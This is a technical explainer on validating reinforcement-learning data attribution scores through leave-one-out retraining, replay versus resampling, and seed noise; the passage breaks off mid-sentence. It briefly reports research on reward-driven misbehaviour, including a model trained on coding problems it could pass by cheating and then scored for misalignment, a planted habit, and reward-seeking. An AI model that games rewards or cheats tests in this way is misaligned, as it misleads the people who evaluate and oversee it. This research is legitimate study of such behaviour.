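# Testing reinforcement learning data attribution by retraining with shared random seeds

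## What an attribution score claims and why it needs a test

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring its actions, and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs and controllers for simulated robots, and to shape large language models after their initial training on text. Training data attribution is the attempt to trace a trained model's behaviour back to the data that caused it. Most attribution methods assume a fixed data set, but in online reinforcement learning the model produces its own training data as it learns. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) was the first study of attribution in this setting.

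OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that calls for such a tool. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors more and more often. The mentions were concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the words with outputs on the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the nerdy style tended to score the outputs with the words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the audited data sets. This is good evidence that the reward contributed to the habit, but it does not measure how often the words would have appeared without the reward, or show which of the rewarded responses were responsible.

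### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. In each situation, it assigns a probability to each possible action. For a robot, an action is a motor command. For a language model, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the situation is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far.

In each round of training, the policy uses its current parameters to collect a batch of rollouts. A rollout, or episode, is one complete interaction, such as one attempt at a landing or one response to a prompt. A reward function scores the rollouts. The training program turns the rewards into advantages, which estimate how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual result in that situation. It then updates the parameters to make actions with positive advantages more probable and actions with negative advantages less probable, discards the batch, and samples a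 new one from the updated policy. Algorithms that learn only from fresh samples are "on-policy".

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes several passes over each batch in small updates. Its main feature is clipping, which keeps those updates from going too far. For each action, PPO divides the action's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that collected the batch, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It clips the ratio to a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, so the objective stops rising once a good action's probability has increased by a fifth. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and a version with no limit on its updates averaged −0.39. PPO computes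 advantages with the help of a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward still to come. In the language-model version that *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) describes, a reward model scores the response, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model.

A critic for a language model is usually another model of about the same size, which costs a great deal of memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without one. For each question the policy samples a group of $G$ answers, and the group's own average serves as the yardstick. The advantage of answer $i$ is

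$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation. Every token in the answer receives this same advantage, and the update follows PPO's clipped rule. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, but four are enough to see how it works. If two are right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0), the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four are right, or all four wrong, the rewards add nothing to the update, and the variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) filters such groups out. The formula also ties each rollout to its siblings. Take one right answer out of the mixed group and recompute, and the remaining right answer climbs to about +1.41 while the wrong ones move to −0.71. GRPO remains in current use, often without the original penalty for drift, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026).

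### What the score predicts

An attribution score is a number that predicts how much a piece of training data changed a chosen measurement of the trained model. The piece may be a single recorded step, a rollout or a whole batch. The measurement, or readout, may be the average return (total reward per episode) or the rate at which a language model shows some behaviour. For example, if the readout is how often the model mentions goblins, a high score for one rollout predicts that the model would mention them less if it were trained without that rollout.

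The cheaper family of methods multiplies gradients. The gradient of a loss (a measure of error) is the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, and training steps go the opposite way. TracIn, the method of Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, takes the gradient of the loss on a training example $z$ and the gradient of the loss on a test example $z'$, and computes their dot product. When the two point the same way the product is positive, and a step that reduces the error on $z$ also reduces it on $z'$. The score sums this over every step $t$ at which the run used $z$:

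$$\mathrm{score}(z,z') = \sum_{t \in S(z)} \eta_t \; g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z')$$

Here $S(z)$ is the set of those steps, $\eta_t$ is the step size, and $g_t(z)$ and $g_t(z')$ are the two gradients at the model's parameters at step $t$. The approximation is good for single steps. Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual loss changes for a step on a small classifier of handwritten digits.

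Hu and colleagues adapted this to PPO one round at a time. Each record in a round's batch contains a situation, the action taken, its reward and its advantage estimate. They score a record by the dot product between its PPO gradient and the gradient of a target, which is either the log-probability of a particular action or a stand-in for expected return that they compute from the same batch. Shu and colleagues score whole language-model responses. Their target is a set of worked solutions that people preferred, and they discard every response with a negative score before the update.

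A dot product inside one round leaves out whatever happens in later rounds, so the second family of methods tries to track a record's effect through them. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the small parameter shift that leaving out one record would have caused at its own update. It then calculates how each later update would change the size and direction of that shift, and converts the final shift into a change in the readout. A further term estimates how the shifted policy would have sampled different rollouts in later rounds. Including these later effects can reverse a score's sign. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Liu and colleagues found records that looked harmful over a short horizon but were beneficial in the long run. The method relies on a chain of approximations, each valid only for small shifts. They also derived it for plain gradient descent, but their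 experiments used Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter.

### Why a score cannot vouch for itself

Both kinds of score are calculated from the one training run that took place. The forecast is about a run without the rollout, so no calculation on the original run can confirm it.

This gap is deliberate in TracIn. Pruthi and colleagues aimed to explain how the loss changed from the start to the end of training, and they contrast this with influence functions, an older technique that approximates the effect of dropping an example and retraining. Hu and colleagues concede that their framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation".

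Indirect checks of an attribution score are weaker evidence than they seem. Pruthi and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard picture data set, and recovered more than 80% of them in the first fifth of TracIn's ranking. This is decent evidence that the score finds odd examples, but it doesn't test whether the score predicts the effect of removing them. Hu and colleagues came closer to testing that. They dropped the records with negative scores from a round, repeated that round's update and got higher returns. But they removed the records as one large set and looked only one round ahead, so the result shows that the discarded records did harm on balance, and any single score could still have been far off. When they filtered round after round, dropping every record with a negative score often worked less well than dropping only some. They suggest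 this is probably because the influences of separate records do not simply add up.

A score can also look right for the wrong reason. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used GRPO to reinforce a small language model's planted habit of answering one nonsense word with another, then checked whether gradient methods could find the training steps that held the responsible rollouts. The methods found them at more than four times the rate of chance, but so did a control that ranked steps only by the size of their gradients, ignoring the habit. On two of three seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers), this control matched or beat the best real method. Without the control, the result would have looked like successful attribution. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark that covers data selection, toxicity filtering and the tracing of facts in language models, found that no attribution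 method won on every task and that simple baselines that do no attribution were sometimes good enough.

The direct check is to remove the data, retrain and compare the readouts. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, did this for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on images of digits, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. The method has worked less well on deep networks, in ways that inspecting the scores would not have revealed. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), influence functions in neural networks often fail to predict the effect of retraining, though they give accurate answers to a different question. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) found that the predictions are accurate for only a limited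 time as training continues on the altered loss.

Pruthi and colleagues point out a problem with the test itself. When a data set contains near copies, deleting one of them is likely to change nothing, even though the copies together matter a great deal. This is of some concern in reinforcement learning, where a policy with repetitive behavior can produce many similar rollouts in one round. But the problem applies more to removing items one at a time than to removal in general, because an experimenter who removes all the copies together should see their joint effect. The practical objection is the amount of computation required. Shu and colleagues call exact leave-one-out retraining, which needs a separate run for each missing item, computationally impossible at the scale of modern models.

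### Data that the run itself produces

In supervised learning, removing a training example is at least easy to describe, because the data set exists before training begins. Removing one labelled picture from a set of 50,000 leaves the other 49,999 unchanged.

A reinforcement learning run has no such data set until it is over. Suppose an experimenter deletes one rollout from round 3. The parameters at the end of the round come out slightly different, so in round 4 the policy gives slightly different probabilities to its actions. At some point this changes which token is sampled, and the response differs from there on and gets its own reward. The next update then uses that response. By the last round the edited run may share few rollouts with the original. *DeepSeekMath* suggests how much the origin of the data matters by comparing a model fine-tuned on correct answers sampled from the starting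 model with one fine-tuned on correct answers sampled from the model as it stood at that point in training. The two did about equally well early on, but the second later pulled clearly ahead. The paper's explanation is that the current model's answers had by then moved well away from the starting model's.

Hu and colleagues call this a circular dependency between data and model. They warn that scores which ignore it may carry errors that compound exponentially over rounds, and that gradients cannot pass through the sampling step, because a random draw of an action has no derivative. For these reasons, they limit attribution to a single round. The sampling term in Liu and colleagues' estimator tries to extend attribution beyond one round. Anyone who retrains must also choose between replaying the old rollouts and letting the changed policy collect new ones, because the two measure different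 effects. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues analysed the errors of attribution methods that follow a training run step by step, but they worked with supervised classification and language modelling and left open whether the same patterns appear in reinforcement learning.

### Where chance enters

Two runs of the same program with nothing removed will usually end in different models, because training depends on chance at many points. For most of these the program takes numbers from a pseudorandom generator, and the seed is the value that starts the generator off. The sources are these:

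- Initial weights. A control policy normally starts from random parameters. A language model starts from an existing checkpoint, so only new parts, such as the output layer of a PPO critic, begin at random.
- Prompt order. Each round takes its questions from a larger pool, in an order that the program shuffles.
- Action or token sampling. The policy supplies probabilities and a random draw settles the action, thousands of times or more in a single round.
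- The environment. One version of the standard Atari test bed has "sticky actions": with probability 0.25 the game repeats the agent's previous action, whatever the agent chose. A language model answering a fixed question has no counterpart to this unless it uses tools or talks to someone.
- Minibatch order. The program splits a batch into small portions at random before updating on them.
- Dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. Many setups leave it out.
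- Floating-point order. Computers round after each addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and a graphics processor may add the same terms in a different order each time.

No seed controls the last of these. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) found that users of cuDNN, a widely used library of GPU routines, can only turn its nondeterministic operations on or off. Turning them off slows those operations by roughly 15%.

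Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a single source of randomness could substantially change agents' performance. They built a fully repeatable training program for the Atari game Breakout, then introduced one source of randomness at a time, training five agents for each. They attribute the changes to a "cascading effect" in which a small early difference gives two agents different experiences, these push their policies apart, and the policies collect experiences that differ still more. Deleting a rollout can start the same cascade, so the difference between a run with the rollout and a run without it mixes the rollout's effect with luck. Liu and colleagues warn that the effect of a single record is often negligible even though the variation due to luck is not.

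## Choosing what is removed and what is allowed to change

"Retrain without this rollout" can mean several different experiments, and their results can differ even in sign. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, classifies these experiments by the unit that the experimenter perturbs, what happens to later data, and the final quantity of interest. None of these choices determines the others. The experimenter must also choose what, if anything, replaces the removed item, and needs to fix all four choices before running anything. Otherwise, a disagreement between a score and the retraining result could mean either that the score is wrong or that it predicts the result of a different experiment.

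### The unit of removal

The smallest unit removed is one appearance of a record in one minibatch. PPO passes over each batch several times, so every record takes part in several updates, and Liu and colleagues define their removal experiment for just one of them. In their experiments with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, PPO made 20 passes over each batch, so deleting one appearance leaves the record in 19 other updates. This is a much weaker intervention than deleting the record entirely.

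Hu and colleagues remove whole records, each covering one step of an episode. PPO's advantage for a step includes a discounted share of what happened later in the episode, so deleting the record for step 50 removes that step's own gradient but leaves its reward in the stored advantages of earlier steps. Deleting the whole rollout avoids this problem. The rollout is also the natural unit for language models, where the reward usually applies to the whole response, and Hu and colleagues switch to prompt-response pairs there.

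In GRPO, the smallest unit an experimenter can delete without changing the advantages of the remaining answers is the whole group of answers to one question. Removing a group measures the effect of training on that question but can't show which answer mattered. Removing a whole batch is coarser still. Nautiyal points out that methods that store one gradient per training step give every rollout in a step the same score, so they can't separate a rollout that shows a habit from one that doesn't. Such a method could pass a test that removes whole steps, but passing would not be evidence that it can find individual rollouts.

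The experimenter should also specify when the item occurred. Rege attributes effects to an occurrence at a particular point in training, because the same content can affect a learner differently depending on the learner's state. For example, a language model may give the same short answer to a question in round 2 and in round 40. Training on the early copy may teach the model to give that answer, while training on the late copy changes almost nothing because the model already gives it nearly every time.

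### Deletion, zero weight and replacement

An experimenter can remove the first answer from the earlier GRPO group of two right and two wrong answers (rewards 1, 0, 0, 1) in three ways. Deleting it and recomputing the advantages changes those of the other three answers. Computing the advantages first and then giving the first answer zero weight in the update leaves the other three advantages unchanged. The experimenter can also replace the answer with a new one sampled from the same policy on the same question.

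| What happens to the first answer | First position | Other right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original run) | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Zero weight | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Deletion | none | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Replacement, new answer wrong | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Replacement, new answer right | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Zero weight measures what this answer contributed to the update, given that the policy sampled it and its reward counted towards the group's average. Deletion measures what would have happened if the policy had sampled only the other three. The two differ most when the answer is the group's only success. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the advantages are +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Under zero weight, the three failures keep their negative advantages, so the update still pushes the policy away from them. Under deletion, the three remaining rewards are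 equal, so their advantages are zero and the group's rewards add nothing to the update.

This dependence is one reason Shu and colleagues built their filter on PPO instead of GRPO. They acknowledge that PPO still has some of it, because PPO programs commonly rescale advantages across the batch and train the critic jointly with the policy. They treat the advantages as constants when they compute a score, so the score is closest to a prediction of what happens when the episode is given zero weight. A test that deletes the episode and recomputes every advantage would also measure the effect of changes in the other episodes' advantages, which the score leaves out.

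The result also depends on the divisor used to average gradients over a minibatch of $b$ items. Liu and colleagues keep dividing by $b$ after a removal, so each remaining item has the same weight as before. Other training programs may divide by $b-1$, which gives each remaining item slightly more weight. In a minibatch of 64, the increase is only about 1.6% per item, but the removed item supplied only 1/64 of the average, so the two changes are of similar size. Dividing by $b$ compares the removed item's gradient with zero, while dividing by $b-1$ compares it with the average gradient of the other items.

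Replacing an answer tests whether it mattered more than what the policy would usually have produced. The result depends on the new draw, as the table shows, so the experimenter should average over several draws. The experimenter can also keep the text and replace only the reward. In OpenAI's goblin case, for instance, an experimenter could rescore the same responses without the preference for goblins. That would test the effect of the reward, which may be more useful to know, but it wouldn't show what any one response contributed.

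### Replaying old rollouts or collecting new ones

After the removal, training continues, and the experimenter must decide which rollouts the later rounds will use. Fixed-buffer replay reuses the ones from the original run. A 2026 workshop paper, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, calls the removal effect under this rule replay-LOO. Resampled retraining lets the edited policy collect its own rollouts. Liu and colleagues call the removal effect under that rule RL-LOO:

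$$\text{RL-LOO}(z) = f\big(\tilde\theta_T^{\,-z}\big) - f\big(\theta_T\big)$$

Here $z$ is the removed item, $\theta_T$ and $\tilde\theta_T^{\,-z}$ are the final parameters of the original and edited runs, and $f$ is the readout. Replay-LOO is the same difference, except that the edited run trains on the old rollouts.

Suppose a rollout made the policy slightly more likely to try an unusual way of solving equations, and in the next round the policy tried it and earned a high reward. Replay keeps the successful attempt in the data, so the edited model still learns from it and the original rollout gets no credit for the discovery. With resampling, the edited policy may never make the attempt.

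Liu and colleagues separate the two channels in their approximation. Let $\Delta$ be the small difference in parameters that the removal has caused so far. One later update changes it as follows:

$$\Delta_{\text{after}} = \Big(I - \frac{\eta}{b}H\Big)\,\Delta_{\text{before}} + B\,\Delta_{\text{start of round}}$$

The term with $H$ is the optimization effect. Here $\eta$ is the step size, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $H$ is the curvature of the loss summed over the minibatch. In directions where the loss curves upwards, a small enough update shrinks the difference between the runs, and in directions where it curves downwards, the update enlarges it. This happens even if both runs train on identical data. The term with $B$ is the sampling effect. It estimates how the minibatch's gradient changes when a slightly different policy collects the data, and it uses the difference at the start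 of the round because the data is collected then. Replay keeps only the optimization effect, while resampling includes both.

The sampling effect can reverse the sign of an item's measured effect. Rege shows that when an item's weight changes slightly, the effect under resampling equals the average effect under replay plus a correction for the change in which future data the learner receives. The correction is zero in ordinary supervised learning, where later data do not depend on the learner. But in a two-round bandit, where the learner twice picks one of two options with unknown payoffs, Rege proves that the average replay effect can be negative while the resampled effect is positive.

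In the same kind of bandit, however, the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the step size, provided that the policy's probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The effect of a single item normally shrinks only in proportion to the step size, so replay becomes a good substitute when the steps are small enough. Liu and colleagues also derive a bound under which the sampling effect stays modest relative to the optimization effect, but they assume a step size that decreases over rounds and warn that sampling may dominate in other settings. Language model fine-tuning uses small steps, but many token probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, so Rege's guarantee doesn't directly apply.

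More replays cannot close the gap in general. Rege proves that even knowing the replay result and original probability of every possible future is not enough to determine the resampled effect. An exception is a learner that influences future data only through its own actions, such as a language model that answers questions from a fixed list and is scored by a fixed program. An analyst could then reweight the possible futures by how much more or less likely the edited policy was to produce them than the original policy. Each weight would be a product of one ratio per sampled token. Over thousands of tokens, a few futures would probably receive nearly all the weight, so collecting new rollouts looks more practical.

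Replay also has a technical problem, because the old rollouts come from a policy that is not quite the one being trained. The two policies are normally identical at the start of each round, but in replay they already differ, so some actions may be outside PPO's clipping band before the first update. When Liu and colleagues retrain on old rollouts in their filtering method, they penalize drift between successive policies in the retraining run and work in windows of at most five rounds.

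Rege also defines a family of experiments between the two extremes. The edited policy influences data collection for the next $L$ rounds. After that, the data follow the distribution that the original policy would have produced, and the edited model keeps learning from them. Setting $L=0$ gives the average replay effect, and setting $L$ to the number of remaining rounds gives the full resampled effect. These experiments clarify what short-window methods can aim to estimate, and experimenters can vary $L$ to measure how quickly the sampling effect builds up.

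The choice between replay and resampling should depend on the intended use. Replay is the right test for an engineer who wants to prune stored rollouts and train on the rest, while resampling tests whether the model would have learned a behavior if a rollout had not been used. An attribution score without a sampling term predicts the replay effect. If someone uses such a score to make the stronger claim about what the model would have learned, it is fair to test it against resampled retraining. The replay test is still needed to tell whether a failure comes from the missing term or from a bad estimate of the optimization effect. Liu and colleagues ran both kinds of test.

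### The readout and its horizon

For a control task, the obvious readout is the average return. Hu and colleagues give two reasons for not using it directly in their scores. The policy itself determines which situations arise, so there is no fixed validation set, and returns vary a great deal between episodes. They use a surrogate instead:

$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \pi^{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;\hat A^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big]$$

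A fixed reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ supplies situations $s$, actions $a$ and advantage estimates $\hat A^{\text{ref}}$. The surrogate rises when the model $\pi_\theta$ gives more probability to actions that turned out better than usual. Because the reference data are fixed, comparing two models on them requires no new episodes.

Hu and colleagues use the policy at the start of the round as the reference, whereas Liu and colleagues use the policy at the end of the period they study. Liu and colleagues prove that, with exact advantages, a small change in parameters alters the surrogate and the expected return by almost the same amount, with an error that grows with the square of the parameter change. This supports using the surrogate when one record is removed, but the support is weaker when thousands are removed or the edited run has diverged far from the original, because the edited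 policy may reach situations that the reference data do not contain. In practice, the advantages are also only estimates. Using the surrogate both to compute the scores and to judge them can show that the scores predict the surrogate, but not that they predict return, so it is better to measure true return as well. This takes many episodes. When evaluating their trained policies, Liu and colleagues averaged over 32 episodes for Ant and 1,000 for LunarLander.

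The sign is easy to get wrong because it depends on the readout. Liu and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the surrogate, so a negative RL-LOO means removing the item helped, whereas a helpful removal gives a positive number if the readout is plain return.

For a language model, the question is often about a behaviour. Nautiyal's readout is the share of 20 held-out prompts on which the response contains the planted word. This measures what people would see, but it is coarse. It moves in steps of five percentage points, and if the true rate is 50%, sampling one response per prompt gives a standard error of about 11 points. The log-probability of the word is a much finer readout and needs no sampling, but it can show changes of no practical importance. If a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, it is ten times as likely, but users would still hardly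 ever see it.

The experimenter also has to choose the horizon, the number of rounds over which to follow the removal. Liu and colleagues found that short-horizon scores tend to overrate records from late in an episode. Hu and colleagues' removal test used a one-round horizon, where replay and resampling are identical because no later rollouts have entered training. Their result therefore does not help to choose between the two definitions.

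### One run, the average run or the spread of runs

Even with all four choices fixed, the removal effect depends on chance. To handle this, the experimenter can hold the random draws fixed and measure the effect for those draws alone, average the effect over many seeds, or compare the whole distribution of outcomes with and without the item.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make the case for studying a single run. Let $\hat f$ be the predicted readout for a given set of training data and $f$ the readout that training actually produces. Averaged over seeds, the squared error splits into two parts:

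$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better attribution method can reduce the first part. The second part comes from randomness in training, and no prediction based only on the data can remove it. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the initial weights and the order of the data, which makes $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ zero. The task is then to predict the behavior of one particular model, which is in principle possible to do perfectly. For an image classifier, they predicted the loss after dropping a random 1% of the training data, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97.

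They also argue that the single-run problem is more informative. Averaging accurate predictions for individual runs over seeds gives the average effect, but the effect in a particular run cannot be recovered from the average alone. Suppose that removing a rollout raises the rate of a habit from 10% to 20% in half of all runs and lowers it from 10% to 0% in the other half. The average effect is zero, even though removing the rollout changes the rate by ten percentage points in every run.

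The evidence for this approach comes from supervised learning and only partly carries over to reinforcement learning. Ilyas and Engstrom's method requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in an item's weight. Fixed-buffer replay can meet that condition, at least with a smooth training objective. Resampled retraining with fixed random draws generally can't, because as the weight changes, the sampled tokens stay the same until one flips and the rest of that response changes abruptly. The effect is still well defined for one set of random draws, but it may depend on a chance flip that would not have happened with a different seed.

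An average over seeds is the better guide for someone deciding how to train the next model. In one of their tests, Liu and colleagues average 32 independent retraining runs for each set of records they remove. In reinforcement learning, it matters where the averaging starts, because a rollout from round 3 of one run will usually not exist in a run that uses another seed from the beginning. Rege's solution is to keep everything fixed up to and including the round in which the item occurs, and to average only over what could happen afterwards. The experimenter would restore the saved model, optimizer state and rollouts from that round, remove the item, and continue training many times with new random draws. The comparison runs start from the same point with the item left in. Averaging over earlier rounds as well would measure the typical effect of whatever occupies that place in the batch,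 rather than the effect of this rollout.

Removing an example can also change how much results vary between runs while barely changing their average. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how a removal changes the whole distribution of readouts across training runs. It compares distributions by their means, their variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to match the other. In a small curve-fitting task, the example with the largest Wasserstein effect was not the one with the largest effect on the mean. Removing it shifted the mean only modestly but made the results far more variable from run to run. The paper also reports handwritten digits whose removal changed the variance of a classifier's output a great deal and the mean very little, which retraining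 confirmed. These experiments are also supervised, but the idea suits reinforcement learning, where a developer may care more about the chance that a run ends with a severe bad habit than about the average rate of the habit.

This measure can miss changes to individual models. Suppose that half of all runs end with a habit rate of 0% and half with 20%, and that removing a rollout swaps the two groups. Every model's habit rate changes by 20 percentage points, but the distribution stays the same. A developer who wants to know whether the next run is at risk can ignore the swap, but an investigator who wants to know why one particular model has the habit needs to account for it.

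## How seed noise compares with the effect of one episode

Suppose an experimenter removes one rollout, retrains with a new seed, and finds that the rate of a habit has fallen from 70% to 60%. The drop may be due to the missing rollout, or to chance in either training run or either evaluation. The number of runs needed to tell these causes apart depends on how much each can change the rate.

### Two sources of noise in one measurement

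The readout from a single run has three parts: the average that its training data would produce over many seeds, a deviation due to this run's seed, and an error due to finite evaluation. If the last two are independent, their variances add:

$$s^2 = \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{eval}}^2$$

The measured removal effect is the difference between two readouts, so its variance is $2s^2$ when the two runs share no random numbers.

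If each response either shows the behaviour or doesn't, the evaluation part of the variance is $\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2 = p(1-p)/m$, where $m$ is the number of probes and $p$ is the true rate. For 20 probes and a true rate of 0.7, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is about 0.10. For the difference between two such runs it is about 0.145, so evaluation noise alone could easily produce the ten-point drop above. Sampling 2,000 responses instead of 20 cuts the error per run to about 0.01 and usually takes far less compute than another training run, but adding probes doesn't reduce the seed part of the variance.

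In Nautiyal's planted-behaviour study, three runs with identical settings ended with behaviour rates of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7 on 20 probes, giving a standard deviation of 0.30 and a variance of 0.09. Evaluation error at those rates would contribute only about 0.008 of that variance, so roughly nine tenths comes from differences between the trained models. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely, but 20 probes are enough to show that the models at 1.0 and 0.4 differ.

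### What supervised experiments found

Researchers knew of the problem in supervised learning before anyone studied attribution for online reinforcement learning. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) used two data sets small enough to remove every image in turn, one with 150 handwritten digits from three classes and the other with 500 pictures from CIFAR-10. For the full data and for each removal, they trained ten models and kept the last five checkpoints of each, which gave 50 models with the image and 50 without it. Then, for every pair of a training image and a test image, they tested whether the average change in loss differed from zero. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the removal had no effect. A high p-value means that noise hides any effect the removal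 has.

When the ten runs started from different random weights, the p-values averaged 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. When the runs started from the same weights and differed only in how the program divided the data into batches, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. Initial weights were therefore the larger source of noise. The averages are more useful for comparing noise levels than as exact probabilities, because the test treats all 2,500 pairings of a model with the image and a model without it as independent, although only ten runs on each side produced them. Also, a well-calibrated test would average 0.5 if no image had any effect, but the CIFAR-10 average with different starting weights was 0.692.

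Language models start from an existing checkpoint, so their starting point is already fixed, but this helps less as models grow more complex. When only the batches varied, the average p-value on the digits was 0.025 for a two-layer network, 0.370 for a three-layer network, and 0.786 for a vision transformer fine-tuned through small adapter layers. The last two each had about 600,000 trainable parameters, so the number of trainable parameters does not explain the gap between them.

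Nguyen and colleagues also found that an attribution score can be much more stable than the effect it is meant to predict. On the digits with random initial weights, a score based on the angle between two gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, while retraining gave 0.331. Getting the same score from every seed is therefore weak evidence that the removal effect is also the same. Pairs of images with a consistent effect were rare, but Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating attribution methods on them. This makes the test cleaner, but passing it would show little about the many items whose effects are hard to measure.

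Seed noise can be large even when the experimenter removes far more than one example. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained models on hundreds of random halves of a data set, with 20 or 40 seeds for each half, and divided the variance due to seeds by the variance due to which half was used. The median ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for a BERT language model fine-tuned on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for a small GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, seeds caused more variance than the choice of 25,000 images out of 50,000. The lower ratios for the two pretrained models fit the finding that random initial weights add a lot of noise, although the tasks and readouts also differed.

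Experimenters who do remove single examples need many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) checked its scores on the same small GPT-2 model by removing 50 text sequences, one at a time, from a training set of only 1,024. For each of 50 seeds, the experiment trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one sequence missing, a total of 2,550 runs. The 50 removals for each seed shared one full-data model, which saved nearly half the runs needed to train a separate one for each removal.

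### How much reinforcement learning runs vary

Liu and colleagues considered the effect of removing a single record too small, compared with the variation between runs, to give a stable main test. On two simulated robots, they instead removed random sets of 4,096 records, as many as one round collects in their filtering experiments. They tested 100 sets and retrained 32 times for each, with training lasting only two rounds. They did measure single removals in FrozenLake, a small game about crossing a grid of ice, but used 256 retraining runs.

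There is no comparable measurement for single rollouts in a large language model, but experiments that repeat whole training runs show that the variation between runs is often about as large as the effect of changing the training method. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three policies with a reward for accuracy and three with a reward for faithful reasoning. On its measure of behavioural dependence, the accuracy policies scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithful-reasoning policies scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Each result was statistically significant when compared with controls from the same run, so an experiment with only the second accuracy policy would have found a significant effect with the opposite sign to the other five.

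That can happen because a test within one run treats the evaluation samples as the unit of analysis. Adding samples makes the result more precise for that model, but not for the training method. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, instead give each run a single score and compare the runs. They used GRPO to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on coding problems that it could pass by cheating, then scored it for misaligned behaviour in other settings. Five runs from the ordinary model scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Four runs from a model first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described such cheating as acceptable scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The ranges don't overlap. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of five and four puts the four highest together, so the one-sided p-value is 0.008. This is convincing evidence of a difference, but the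 intervention was a corpus of about 200 million tokens. Scores still varied by 0.11 within the first group and 0.18 within the second, and one rollout would have to shift the score by a similar amount to stand out as clearly.

The effects of large interventions are often visible despite seed noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning made models more harmful in every case tested, even though in the most extreme case five runs differing only in seed had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the spread among five repeated fine-tunes was small compared with the effects being studied, which were typically 0.3 to 0.6. That spread also included evaluation error, since each run had only 200 to 245 usable responses.

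Seed noise also depends heavily on the readout. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares three seeds of a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model. Accuracy varied more between seeds than under any change to the data or training recipe that the paper tested. The model failed to give its answer in the requested form between 3% and 41% of the time, depending on the seed. But all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended.

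Seed noise also varies between readouts in reinforcement learning for code. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports that the share of hard problems solved at the first attempt had a standard deviation over three seeds of about half a percentage point or less for 32-billion-parameter models, and between 0.7 and 1 point for 7-billion-parameter models. The rate at which the larger models' programs exceeded their time or memory limits varied more, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.3 points under two training conditions. So the spread of 0.30 in the planted-behaviour study is not typical of all readouts. But low seed noise doesn't guarantee an easy test. If training reliably brings a model to the same accuracy whatever the seed, it may also do so when one rollout is missing, and then the effect is small too.

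### How many runs one removal needs

For two independent groups of runs, one with the episode and one without, the usual approximation for the number of runs in each group is

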